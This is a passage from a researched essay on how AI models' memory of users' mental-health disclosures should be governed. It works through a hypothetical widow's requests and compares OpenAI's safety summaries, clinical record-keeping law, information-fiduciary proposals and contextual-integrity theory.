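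The results also do not separate the effect of the summaries from that of training, because OpenAI taught ChatGPT to use earlier context more carefully at the same time as it introduced the summaries. There is reason to think the training matters. In Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), testers found that chatbots handled clear, single prompts about mental health well but missed "breadcrumbs" of distress in longer conversations. These clues were in the same conversation, so the chatbots did not need long-term memory to find them. Summaries of past conversations would not help a model that overlooks what the user wrote earlier in the current one.

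OpenAI also rated the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. An average of 4.34 could mean that all the notes are nearly right, or that about five in six are perfect and the rest get the lowest score, a difference that matters a great deal to the people the notes describe.

In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This is reassuring for most users, but it is weak evidence about those a mistaken note would affect most, the people who have one and then ask an innocent question about medicines.

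### A note the user cannot switch off

OpenAI says the safety exception that still applies when memory is off also applies to temporary chats. If Mara chose an unpersonalised temporary chat because she wanted a fresh start, ChatGPT might still take into account what she said in August.

Defenders can reply that someone in danger might open a new chat to get an answer that ChatGPT would otherwise withhold. A safeguard she could disable with one click would fail when she most needed it. This is a good argument for a short-lived record confined to serious risk. It would not justify keeping a full therapeutic history against a user's wishes, because most of that history has nothing to do with immediate danger.

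The reply also depends on people knowing about the exception. Christakis (2026) warns in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* that users who are unsure what is confidential may censor themselves or disclose too much under false assumptions. Self-censorship would defeat the purpose of a safety record, because a person's worst thoughts would be missing from it. OpenAI explains the exception on its help pages, but a sentence in the chat window would reach more of the people affected.

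Another objection is that Mara may be unable to see or correct the note. OpenAI tells users how to correct or delete ordinary memories, but its memory help page describes no such control for safety summaries. Jewell and colleagues favour far more remembering, but they also want users to be able to view and correct what a system remembers, find out why it retrieved a particular memory and ask for records about risk to be deleted. However, a blunt note about her worst night could upset Mara, and someone still in danger might delete it to get around the safeguard. A company could meet both concerns by letting users dispute a note and having a trained person decide, though this would mean another stranger reading about that night.

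False notes are hard to avoid because serious risk is rare. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. They are a small fraction of its users, and some will be writing fiction or worrying about a friend. Suppose one user in 1,000 is at serious risk, and a detector finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 900 people and wrongly flag 9,990, or about eleven mistakes for each correct note.

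OpenAI's rule on when notes can be used reduces this problem. A mistaken note should have no effect unless a later conversation also raises a serious safety concern, and the note expires after a while. A single needlessly guarded reply also does less harm than a missed warning, as defenders can point out, but a depressed person who keeps getting evasive answers about her own prescription may stop asking, and she would have no way to find out why the answers had changed.

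### When other people become involved

Detecting risk can also bring other people into a conversation the user thought was private. On 7 May 2026, a week before it described safety summaries, OpenAI began releasing Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets an adult nominate another adult for ChatGPT to alert. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the process. The nominee has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they find a serious concern, the contact receives a brief message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes no chat details.

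These steps address much of the worry about secrecy. The user chooses the contact, and according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT warns the user before a conversation goes to human review under this feature. The sample message includes a caveat that the system may have misread the conversation, but nobody can take back a mistaken alert to a sister or a colleague. Neither of OpenAI's descriptions of the feature mentions safety summaries, so it is unclear whether a stored note can contribute to a review.

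The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* concluded that OpenAI's alerts to parents seem to depend on a user's accumulated history rather than on the severity of what a teenager writes. Testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. They received no alerts for these accounts, and only four on others, where they had entered hundreds of prompts over several weeks.

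The system may instead rarely send alerts, regardless of a user's history. Child psychiatrists judged that 792 prompts on the two older accounts warranted a crisis resource, but these prompts led to only four alerts, so a short test on a new account could easily produce none. OpenAI also told the Institute that alerts start working about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and some of the new accounts had been linked for less time than that. Either way, a teenager who discloses a crisis for the first time may get no alert. If history does matter, a design that relies on it will do least for people who have only just begun to talk.

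Trusted Contact has a different problem for Mara, who says she speaks to nobody and so may have no one to nominate. NPR also reports that a person already in crisis may find it hard to set up. Even a willing friend may not be enough. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told Michigan Public that someone with intent to die needs to reach "a human who's trained in suicide risk assessment". OpenAI says that contacts are not crisis responders and that the feature is no substitute for mental health care.

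Users have less choice when the danger is to someone else. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says the company sends the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to a small team of reviewers, who can ban accounts. Safety summaries also cover harm to others, so the company may record the same statements both to respond carefully and as grounds for punishment. Therapists face a similar conflict, since they must keep records and sometimes warn others, but they work under the rules of a licensed profession. The reviewers may also be overstretched. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

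### The sleeping tablets and the anniversary

An assistant with a memory designed for support would consider Mara's question about sleeping tablets alongside her bereavement, isolation and diagnosis. It could answer the question, suggest she ask a pharmacist whether the tablets are safe with any medicine she takes for depression, and ask how she has been sleeping. It should turn to crisis support only if what she writes that day shows a sign of acute risk. The danger is that the assistant starts to treat every practical question from a widow as a symptom.

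Safety summaries would probably make no difference to this request, because none of Mara's three disclosures is by itself a sign of acute risk. Together, though, they are a reason to consider her question more carefully. If she had written in August that she no longer wanted to live, and the note had not expired, ChatGPT could withhold dangerous details, ask whether she is safe and direct her to a helpline. But if she had since started treatment and only wanted to know whether a new prescription would make her drowsy, ChatGPT might answer warily because of the same note.

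The anniversary plan depends almost entirely on the broader kind of memory. A safety summary should contribute nothing to it unless Mara writes something alarming while planning. An assistant with episodic and semantic memory would have the date of the death. It could check whether Mara still isn't speaking to anyone and, if so, suggest inviting one person instead of arranging a gathering. It could also allow for her depression by keeping the plan small enough to call off on the day.

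It is harder to decide whether the assistant should have raised the anniversary if Mara had not. A therapist might well do so, and the continuity argument seems to favour it. But Jewell and colleagues count retrieving an emotionally harmful event as a failure, and they give no rule for telling a welcome reminder from a cruel one. When they make the plan in September, the assistant could ask Mara whether she wants to hear from it in March.

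## The view that the rules for clinical records should apply

A therapist must follow rules about what to write down about a patient's bereavement, who may read it and how long to keep it. Some people would apply those rules to assistants instead of inventing new ones. They argue that if an assistant remembers Mara's loss, loneliness and depression for her benefit, the company should handle that record as a clinic would. The clinical rules begin with a duty to write things down, although people tend to think of them as rules of secrecy.

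### Why clinicians have to keep records

In New York, a psychologist commits unprofessional conduct by failing to keep an accurate record of each patient's evaluation and treatment, according to NYSED, the state's education department. The psychologist must normally keep the record for at least six years. The Code of Colorado Regulations' *Records Required to Be Kept and Record Retention* requires records to be kept for seven years after treatment ends.

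The American Psychological Association's *Record Keeping Guidelines* (2007) give seven reasons for keeping records. Three concern the client's care. Notes help a psychologist treat the client well, help other professionals involved in the case, and allow a successor to take over if the psychologist falls ill or dies. The other four concern supervision, payment, documenting decisions (especially in high-risk cases) and answering complaints, so a clinical record also serves as evidence about the clinician.

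The guidelines also limit what goes into the record. A psychologist should include only information relevant to the service and consider how the wording might affect the client. If a client is in crisis, the record should make that clear, because behaviour under great stress may not reflect lasting traits. Some clients ask for a minimal record, and the psychologist then has to consider whether treatment is possible on those terms.

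The guidelines are advice, and they rest mostly on law and professional consensus because the association found little research on record keeping. The association scheduled them to expire in February 2017 and told readers to check with it after that date. Even so, the Delaware Administrative Code's *Record Retention* rule, current to September 2024, requires psychologists to follow the most recent version.

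### How US law limits the use of records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law, governs what doctors, hospitals and insurers do with a record once it exists. Federal regulations require them to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only the minimum necessary for their purpose. They may not use a patient's entire medical record unless they can specifically justify needing all of it. The minimum necessary standard therefore limits how information is used, unlike the psychologists' test of what is germane, which limits what is stored.

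The standard has large gaps. It does not apply when one provider discloses information to another for treatment. Fenwick's *HHS’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, a law firm's summary, reported that the health department planned to add an exception for care coordination in August 2026. Providers can also use records without the patient's permission for "health care operations", which include staff training, quality improvement and business planning.

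HIPAA protects psychotherapy notes more strongly than the rest of the medical record. The eCFR's *Definitions*, last amended in 2013, describe these as a mental health professional's notes on the contents of a counselling conversation, kept separate from the rest of the record. They exclude prescriptions, test results and any summary of the diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan or progress. The therapist who wrote the notes may use them for treatment. Most other uses require the patient's written authorisation, which the provider cannot combine with permission for anything else. The exceptions include supervised training, the provider's defence against a lawsuit by the patient, and serious threats to safety. The American Psychiatric Association points out that insurers may not see the notes for payment audits.

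Under these rules, Mara's diagnosis would be in the ordinary record, which many hospital staff can use, while a therapist's separate notes on what she said about her marriage would be better protected. Claude's default setting does almost the reverse, since it filters out the diagnosis but may keep details about the people in her life.

Another set of rules, known as Part 2, covers federally assisted treatment for drug and alcohol problems. Regulators wrote it because fear of exposure was keeping people from getting help. The Federal Register's *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records* (2017) lists what patients could lose through disclosure, including a job, a home, custody of a child and their liberty. The current text, in the eCFR's *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records*, aims to ensure that a patient "is not made more vulnerable by reason of the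 availability of their record" than someone with the same disorder who never sought treatment. This may be the most useful idea for an assistant's designers to borrow, and it would mean that Mara should be no worse off for confiding in an assistant than if she had kept quiet.

A recent change to Part 2, with a compliance date of 16 February 2026, makes it easier to share records for care. A patient can give a single consent for all future uses in treatment, payment and operations, according to HHS, the US health department. It remains illegal to use the records against the patient in legal proceedings without consent or a court order. Counsellors' separate session notes now need their own consent, much like psychotherapy notes. HHS has also set up a civil enforcement programme.

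### Turning the norms into rules for memory

A company could adopt some of these norms without adopting the rest. The table translates each one into a rule for an assistant.

| Clinical norm | Possible rule for an assistant's memory |
|---|---|
| Record what care needs and no more | Save only what would change future help, in neutral words and with a date |
| Keep intimate detail apart from the working record | Store the personal story separately and keep it out of unrelated conversations |
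| Fix a retention period | Delete a sensitive note on a set date unless the user renews it |
| Let the person read and correct the record | Show the user every note, including inferences, with a way to correct or delete it |
| Log access | List the conversations, employees and connected apps that have used the note |
| Bar other uses | Never use the note for advertising, sales or prolonging a conversation |
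| Allow narrow exceptions for danger | Override the other rules only for a serious and imminent threat, and tell users about this in advance |

Some of these norms would have to change to suit an assistant, starting with retention. The periods in New York and Colorado are minimums, designed to stop clinicians from discarding records too early. The psychologists' guidelines suggest keeping records for seven years after the last service for adults, and longer for some children. A person who uses an assistant every day has no last service, so the seven years would never begin. The guidelines also advise weighing the benefits of keeping an old record against the risk that it is obsolete. Under that advice, an assistant would probably keep a remark like Mara's in May for months at most.

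Patients' right to read their records is also limited. HIPAA entitles them to inspect most of their records, but not psychotherapy notes. A licensed professional can also withhold other records if seeing them is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety. The patient can then ask for a review by a second professional who had no part in the decision. A similar review could settle disputes over OpenAI's safety summaries, but the exception for danger gives a company little reason to hide everyday notes about Mara.

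Patients can request an amendment to their records, but many laws forbid clinicians from removing information from them. Mara can delete a saved note in ChatGPT or Claude, so copying the clinical rules would give her less control over deletion than she has now.

Logging would give users a record of access to their information, which they mostly lack now. HIPAA gives patients a right to an accounting of certain disclosures to others. ChatGPT lists sources under a reply to help explain the reply, rather than to record access. On its plans for organisations, Anthropic applies its standard access logging to memory entries but does not log the edits that individual members make. An access log for Mara would need to cover the company's staff and any app that received a note. The log would also need protection, because a list of the times when her depression was relevant would be revealing.

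The limits on marketing would need the most rewriting. HIPAA generally requires a patient's authorisation before a provider uses health information for marketing, but it exempts face-to-face communication. A provider can also describe its own health-related products without authorisation unless a third party pays it to do so. These exceptions may be reasonable for a doctor who recommends a clinic's grief group. But if a company treated a chat as a face-to-face meeting, the exceptions could allow its assistant to make Mara a personal recommendation based on her loneliness, which is the kind of leverage that worries people most. A rule for assistants would have to cover both what the assistant says in conversation and the company's own products.

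### When danger overrides confidentiality

HIPAA allows but does not require a provider to disclose information if the provider believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat. The recipient must be reasonably able to help, and may be the person under threat.

State law sometimes requires a therapist to protect someone a patient may harm. The best-known case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, decided by California's Supreme Court in 1976. A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he later killed her. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.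 Many states now have some version of this duty, while others only permit a warning.

Supporters of the clinical model can cite this ruling as evidence that confidentiality and public safety can coexist. But the court based the duty to warn on the therapist's relationship with the patient and on the standards of a profession trained to judge danger. A therapist can ask questions and see how a patient reacts before deciding whether to warn anyone. A company that screens millions of conversations usually starts with text from someone it has never met, and a duty to warn could lead it to report many false alarms to other people.

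HIPAA's exception also lets providers give the authorities some information to identify a person who has admitted taking part in a violent crime, but not if the person made the admission in therapy. The law treats preventing future harm differently from reporting what someone confessed while seeking help. Companies could make the same distinction for an assistant's memory, and never use a safety exception as a reason to search old notes for wrongdoing.

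### Where the comparison breaks down

Psychologists can lose their licence, and a licensing board can investigate complaints about them. Trainees work under supervision. Nobody licenses an AI assistant, and users can't report one to a professional board. Licensing gives the patient an identifiable person who is responsible for the notes, though it doesn't prevent every misuse of health information. The online therapy company BetterHelp faced US enforcement for sharing users' health information with advertisers, even though its therapists were licensed.

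US federal courts also generally cannot force therapists to reveal confidential conversations with their patients, under a privilege the Supreme Court recognised in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). The privilege covers licensed professionals, so Mara could not rely on it for what she told a general assistant. Calling an assistant's memory "clinical" could lead her to expect confidentiality that the company cannot provide.

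A more basic difficulty is that an assistant has no treatment purpose, and the "minimum necessary" standard only makes sense when there is a purpose to measure necessity against. A therapist treating Mara for depression can judge whether a detail matters to the treatment. An assistant may help her with a lease on Monday and a medicine on Tuesday, so almost anything she says could be useful eventually. If the purpose is just to personalise replies, the standard excludes very little. To make it work, the company would have to attach a purpose to each sensitive note and prevent the system from using the note for anything else.

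The duty to keep records may be a reason not to imitate clinicians. A psychologist has to document treatment because other people may need to continue it or judge it. Mara does not enter treatment when she tells an assistant that her husband died. If the company created a clinical file for her, it would hold a lasting record of her mental health without taking on a clinician's responsibilities. The company may well need evidence of how its assistant responded to a user in danger, but it can restrict access to that evidence and keep it out of later conversations.

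Supporters can accept all this and still defend most of the rules in the table, since a company does not need a licence to set expiry dates or keep access logs. The company has no professional obligation to put the patient's interests first, but some legal scholars have proposed creating one.

### A duty of loyalty to users

Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, which means they must act in the interests of people who depend on them. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some technology companies should be treated as "information fiduciaries", because users hand over personal information but cannot see what happens to it, and the companies encourage their trust. These companies would owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor owes a patient.

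The proposal suits assistants because the duties come from dependence and trust, which don't require the assistant to be a therapist. A duty of loyalty would also directly address the company's leverage over users. If the company used Mara's loneliness to sell her a subscription, it could be liable even if it had stored the information securely and she had clicked "agree".

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. If the company profits by holding users' attention and selling targeted advertising, loyalty to users would conflict with the business itself. A doctor's interests can also conflict with a patient's, but medicine does not normally depend on that conflict for income. Khan and Pozen thought courts would probably interpret the duty to users loosely enough to leave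 the business model intact. They also feared that the language of trust would make dominant companies look respectable and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking them up or restricting how they earn money.

Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that duties to shareholders do not entitle directors to break the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to obey it while seeking profit, as they do with other regulations. Governments could still enforce competition law and pass other privacy rules.

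This answers the legal objection well, but the problem of incentives remains. A company under pressure to grow will tend to read a vague duty in its own favour, and users will struggle to prove that a particular reply was disloyal. Khan and Pozen were writing mainly about social media funded by advertising. The conflict may be weaker for an assistant funded by subscriptions, but the company still gains when a lonely user renews. Courts could enforce the duty much more easily if lawmakers banned specific uses, such as using remembered distress to sell something, instead of only requiring the company to serve Mara's interests.

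### Where companies already draw a line

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict memory for customers with obligations under HIPAA. OpenAI turns improved memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for medical organisations, but administrators can make it available. Improved memory also falls outside OpenAI's business associate agreement, a contract in which a supplier promises to protect a HIPAA-covered organisation's patient information. OpenAI tells customers not to enter patient information when using the feature. Anthropic does not offer Claude's memory to organisations with HIPAA agreements.

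Neither company's help page explains the restriction, and HIPAA does not ban memory itself. One plausible reason is that memory copies information into new conversations, which makes it harder to show who used the information and why. The result is odd, because a nurse whose hospital has switched on improved memory should not enter Mara's diagnosis while using it, but Mara can type the same diagnosis into her own account at home and ChatGPT may remember it.

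For consumers, Health in ChatGPT lets users connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, says that the company does not use the synced data to target advertisements or train its foundation models. But OpenAI may use conversations that refer to the data to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. If memory is on, these conversations can also create memories that personalise future chats.

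The notice therefore restricts some uses of the connected records but does not keep health information separate from the rest of ChatGPT. Suppose Mara connects her doctor's records and asks about an antidepressant. The special terms still cover the records, but a memory of the conversation could influence a later reply about holidays. She can prevent this by using a temporary chat or turning memory off. A clinic that followed the norm of separation would keep the information separate without the patient having to arrange it.

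Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy*, which covers personal use of Claude, defines health data broadly enough to include diagnoses, medicines and information from which someone could infer a health condition. This definition might cover Mara's question about sleeping tablets, though bereavement and loneliness fit less clearly. Both companies wrote their notices partly for states with consumer health privacy laws, so the wording reflects the categories in those laws more than what a user would find painful to see again.

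### Two notes about Mara

The clinical norms are easier to judge when applied to an actual entry. After Mara's messages in the spring, a system could write a full narrative:

> Mara's husband died in March and she has struggled since. In May she said she speaks to nobody. In June a doctor diagnosed depression. She is loneliest in the evenings and responds well to warmth.

Or it could write a minimal note that records only what the assistant should do differently:

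> Since March, anything written or planned for Mara should be for her alone, not for a couple. Don't ask why. Keep plans easy to cancel. Ask her in December whether this still applies.

| Situation | With the full narrative | With the minimal note |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to the landlord | The assistant can mention the death if the lease requires it, but might also include her depression | It writes in her name and asks whether anyone else is on the lease |
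| Renewing the subscription | It can ask whether she still uses the service, or aim a sales pitch at her evenings | It can suggest a plan for one person, with no mention of loneliness to exploit |
| Question about sleeping tablets | It has reason to take extra care | It has no such reason |
| Plan for the anniversary | It knows roughly when he died and that she was isolated in May | It suggests something she can cancel, and she supplies the rest |
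| A stranger reads the note | The stranger learns of her bereavement, isolation and diagnosis | The stranger might guess at a death or a separation |

The last sentence of the narrative, that Mara responds well to warmth, is the most dangerous. The system inferred this without her saying it. It helps little with any of her four requests but would be useful to anyone trying to persuade her. The psychologists' test of what is germane would probably exclude it, as would a rule against storing inferences the user has not confirmed.

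The minimal note works well enough for the letter, the subscription and the anniversary, but it doesn't help with the sleeping tablets, where a mistake could do the most harm. A clinician would not accept a note that left out the diagnosis and the list of medicines, because both belong in the working record to make the next prescription safe. An assistant could instead ask what else she is taking and whether she has any relevant conditions, as a pharmacist would. Her answer in September would be more reliable than a note from June, but it would still miss any danger she chose not to mention.

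A careful reader might still suspect Mara's depression from the minimal note, which says "Keep plans easy to cancel" because of it. The full story also remains in the chat log unless she deletes it, so the minimal note mainly protects her from having that story routinely reused.

A clinic could keep both notes, with the working facts in the main record and the therapist's account of the conversations stored separately. That separation works because the therapist and the billing clerk are different people. With an assistant, the same model may discuss Mara's grief in the morning and write to her landlord in the afternoon, so the software has to keep the fuller note out of the second conversation. When she asks for help with the anniversary, the assistant could ask whether she wants it to use what she said in the spring, and open the fuller note only if she agrees.

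## The view that each use should be judged by its context

The software needs a way to decide when to use Mara's fuller note, so that it opens the note for the anniversary but keeps it out of the letter to her landlord. Supporters of the fourth view think this decision matters more than any general rule about storage. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives them a method for making it.

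### Settings, norms and flows

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) developed the theory to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. Cameras and shopper cards mostly record things that a passer-by could see, so they are hard to criticise if privacy just means secrecy. Nissenbaum borrowed the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life consists of separate spheres, and argued that each has its own norms about information. Some govern which facts people may reveal in a setting, and others govern where those facts may go next. In medicine, for example, it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not one's salary (Zimmer, 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*).

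Nissenbaum gave a fuller version in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She defines a context as a structured part of social life with its own roles, activities, norms and ends. Its norms about information specify the five parameters introduced earlier: sender, recipient, subject, type of information and transmission principle. Besides confidentiality and consent, a transmission principle can be need, legal compulsion, sale or reciprocity. A street camera, for example, removes reciprocity because passers-by can see one another but not whoever is watching the footage.

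A setting's norms are worth keeping because they serve its purposes. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) says she gave these purposes too little emphasis in earlier work and now treats them as the essence of a setting. Health care, for example, aims to relieve pain and cure disease. Confidentiality protects the individual patient, but it also serves these aims, because patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away.

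To judge a new practice, an analyst describes it as a flow of information, identifies the setting, fills in the five parameters and compares the result with the norms already in force. A departure from those norms counts as a violation at first sight, but the analyst can still approve it after considering three things:

- who gains and who loses
- what the practice does to values such as freedom and fairness
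- whether it serves the ends of the setting better than the old practice did

A doctor who reports a patient's infectious disease to health officials departs from strict confidentiality. Nissenbaum accepts this because it serves the purposes of health care, not because of a general trade-off between the patient's interests and other people's.

### The same diagnosis in four requests

Claude's default filter and the EU's special categories both start from the type of information. Nissenbaum objects to any account of privacy that depends on a single factor, such as whether information is "sensitive". When the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data, people were angry about who had received it and about the lack of consent. Nissenbaum also rejects the idea that privacy means data minimisation, so under this theory a company does nothing wrong merely by holding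 Mara's diagnosis.

Nissenbaum allows shortcuts in carefully defined settings. A hospital, for example, might reasonably put mental disorders in a separate category that fewer staff can see. But a hospital's users are known to be clinicians and its subjects patients, whereas a general assistant can't assume who its users are or whom the information is about.

The table applies the five parameters to Mara's requests in September, using her depression each time.

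| | Letter to the landlord | Renewing the subscription | Question about sleeping tablets | Plan for the anniversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mara | Mara | Mara | Mara |
| Type of information | Diagnosis of depression | Diagnosis of depression | Diagnosis of depression | Diagnosis of depression |
| Sender | The assistant, writing for Mara | Mara, through what she wrote in June | Mara, through what she wrote in June | Mara, through what she wrote in June |
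| Recipient | Her landlord | The assistant as adviser, and possibly its company as seller | The assistant as a source of health information | The assistant as helper with a private occasion |
| Transmission principle | Only what the letter needs and she approves | For her benefit, not the seller's | Need, because the fact may affect her safety | Her permission, since she has raised the death but not the diagnosis |
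| Does the flow fit? | No, unless she wants the landlord to know | Not as a way to sell to her, though it could be a reason to make cancelling easy | Yes, if the assistant uses it to answer more safely | Yes, if the assistant asks first |

A filter for health information would treat all four columns alike. The letter is the easiest to distinguish because the diagnosis would reach a new person. In the other three columns, Mara is talking to the same assistant, run by the same company, and only its role changes. Nissenbaum's theory accounts for this change because it identifies senders and recipients by the capacity in which they act. An assistant that gives health information is a different recipient from one that sells a subscription, even if the same model does both.

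The bottom row still requires judgement. If Mara had fallen behind with the rent while she was ill, she might want the landlord to know why.

### Whether a memory counts as a flow

Nissenbaum uses "flow" for the passage of information from one party to another. In June the diagnosis passed from Mara to the assistant and its company. If a reply in September mentions her depression, the information passes back to Mara, who already knows it, so this barely counts as a flow. If the assistant uses the diagnosis to shape a recommendation without mentioning it, the information passes to no one new. The original definition therefore works least well where a company has the most room to use the information as leverage.

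One way to repair it is to look again at the transmission principle. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* that memory changes this principle even when the sender and recipient stay the same. Something a person said once, for one task, becomes available in every later conversation. If Mara wrote in June on the understanding that she was getting help that evening, using her words to sell her something in September breaks the condition under which she shared them. But she never stated a condition, so somebody has to work out what it was.

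Another option is to add a sixth parameter for use. Anupam Datta, who helped formalise the theory, has urged Nissenbaum to do this, pointing out that US health and financial privacy rules often refer to how an organisation uses information. Nissenbaum is "increasingly persuaded", partly because a company can get data by buying the company that has it, even where the rules restrict transfers between the two. For an assistant's memory, this seems the better option because a rule can name the permitted purpose directly, without treating every reply as a new transfer.

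A memory can reach someone new when people share an account. One of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed used a sibling's paid ChatGPT account. If Mara shared an account like that, a relative could learn about her depression from a reply that mentioned it.

Another problem is how to treat inferences, such as a diagnosis guessed from a question about a medicine. Nissenbaum compares data to a food chain, in which an analyst derives higher-order facts from lower-order ones, and asks whether the norms for the original facts are enough to govern the derived ones. Taheri and colleagues recommend showing users each inference so they can confirm or discard it.

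### What people judge fitting

If norms decide which uses are acceptable, researchers should be able to learn those norms by asking people. In 2025, Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Each participant read 30 very short scenarios in which their ChatGPT conversations went to an outside organisation. They rated how appropriate and how concerning each scenario was, which produced 9,000 ratings on each question.

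The researchers randomly varied seven details in the vignettes. The recipient could be a hospital, an insurance company, a big technology company or one of four others, in the United States, the EU or China. Its purpose might be, for example, assessing mental health or personalising adverts. It might receive all of the conversations or only those on one subject, such as health. The other details were whether the user had consented, whether the conversations were anonymous and whether software had removed identifying details.

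Only the safeguards made a detectable difference; whether a hospital or an insurer received the data did not, nor did whether the conversations were about health. Ratings of appropriateness were about 4 points lower when the organisation collected the data without telling users than when it asked for consent first. Ratings were about the same when it told users without asking for consent as when it asked. Leaving in identifying details lowered ratings by 2 points, and failing to anonymise the conversations lowered them by 1.4. These effects were small relative to the average rating of 37.6 and the wide variation in individual ratings.

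This fits poorly with contextual integrity, which implies that the recipient and the type of information should matter. Nissenbaum cites two earlier vignette studies, written with Kirsten Martin, in which people took account of all five parameters. Tran and colleagues suggest that their participants may have seen any sharing of chatbot data as a problem, whoever received it. If so, a trusted recipient could have improved the ratings only slightly.

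Another part of their survey fits the theory better. On a scale where 50 was neutral, participants rated letting a chatbot use their chat history to personalise its answers at 62.9 on average. They rated using it for product recommendations at 46.9 and using it to make their social media posts more popular at 26.6. They were more willing to have the information used where they had shared it than elsewhere. Tran and colleagues added these questions after registering their original plan, so the pattern needs confirming. They also did not ask how people would feel if a chatbot brought up a death or a diagnosis in an unrelated conversation.

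Taheri and colleagues came closer to that question in a study published in September 2026. They interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they told assistants and what happened when the assistants remembered it. Two participants reported a mental health disability. One of them, who has an anxiety disorder, described a norm much like those in the theory. This participant saw no need to mention the disorder when asking ChatGPT to format a bibliography, but did see a need when asking for feedback on writing, because harsh criticism could do harm.

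When asked what they had told an assistant about their disability, half of the participants first described an instruction rather than a diagnosis. For example, they might say only that they use a screen reader. This supports the minimal kind of note about Mara, an instruction to keep plans easy to cancel with no reason given.

The interviews also suggest that the recipient matters more than the vignettes implied. Six participants, who mainly thought of the assistant as a helper that would not judge them, found it easier to disclose a disability to it than to people. Three, who were thinking of the company that stores the data, disclosed less to an assistant than to a person they trusted. The two studies are compatible, because Tran and colleagues compared one outside organisation with another, whereas these participants weighed the assistant against the company behind it. Mara, too, may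 feel differently about her disclosures depending on whether she is thinking of the assistant or the company.

Seven of the 12 participants welcomed memory because it saved them from repeating themselves. But the assistant also used stored facts where they didn't belong. After one participant mentioned that caregivers help in the morning, the assistant ended every answer about drinking water with a reminder to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap. For another, it named the same wheelchair-taxi company in every reply about a trip.

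Participants said a remembered fact was welcome if it was relevant to the current task and the assistant explained where the fact came from and why it was mentioning it. Both tests apply to any category of fact, although some participants also wanted rules for particular categories. One did not want an assistant to save anything medical, and another might not want it to remember questions about "feminine health".

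These tests also help explain why four of the eight people who discussed a "remember this?" control for each message did not want it. One of them said it was impossible to define in advance when a fact would be relevant.

Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these views are. Most participants were experienced with technology, and they described incidents from memory. Disability also differs from grief, since a wheelchair user may need step-free access for life, while a widow's needs may change within months.

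### Gemini's rule in practice

Google has stated a use rule of this kind for Personal Intelligence, a feature it launched in January 2026 that lets Gemini draw on a user's email, photos and other Google services. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) says that Gemini aims to avoid "proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health" but will discuss such data if the user asks.

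The rule gives the right result for Mara's letter. Gemini might be able to find an email from her doctor, but it should not assume that her health has anything to do with the lease. For the anniversary, she could ask it to take her depression into account. The rule is harder to apply to the sleeping tablets because she has raised a health question but not her diagnosis, so it is unclear whether allowing for her depression would be a proactive assumption or part of answering her. Under a cautious reading of the rule, Gemini would not use her diagnosis in the one request where doing so might protect her.

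The rule is only partly contextual, because it still starts from a category of sensitive data. Google names health as an example, and bereavement may not count as sensitive. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, acknowledges that the model won't always have information about a divorce or a death in the family, and might suggest an anniversary dinner for a partner the user is no longer with. A rule against assumptions about health would not prevent that suggestion. Gemini may also miss a user's corrections, so Mara might have to tell it about her husband's death more than once.

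Gemini tries to explain which connected sources it has used, which partly meets the provenance test that Taheri and colleagues describe. But "aims to avoid" is a statement of intent, and neither Google document reports how often Gemini succeeds.

### An assistant that belongs to no one setting

In 2025 the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis criticized the whole approach in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*. Diamantis argues that new technologies create settings that have not yet developed norms of their own. Analysts then have to look for an older setting that resembles the new one, as when they compared search engines to public libraries. The result depends on which comparison they choose.

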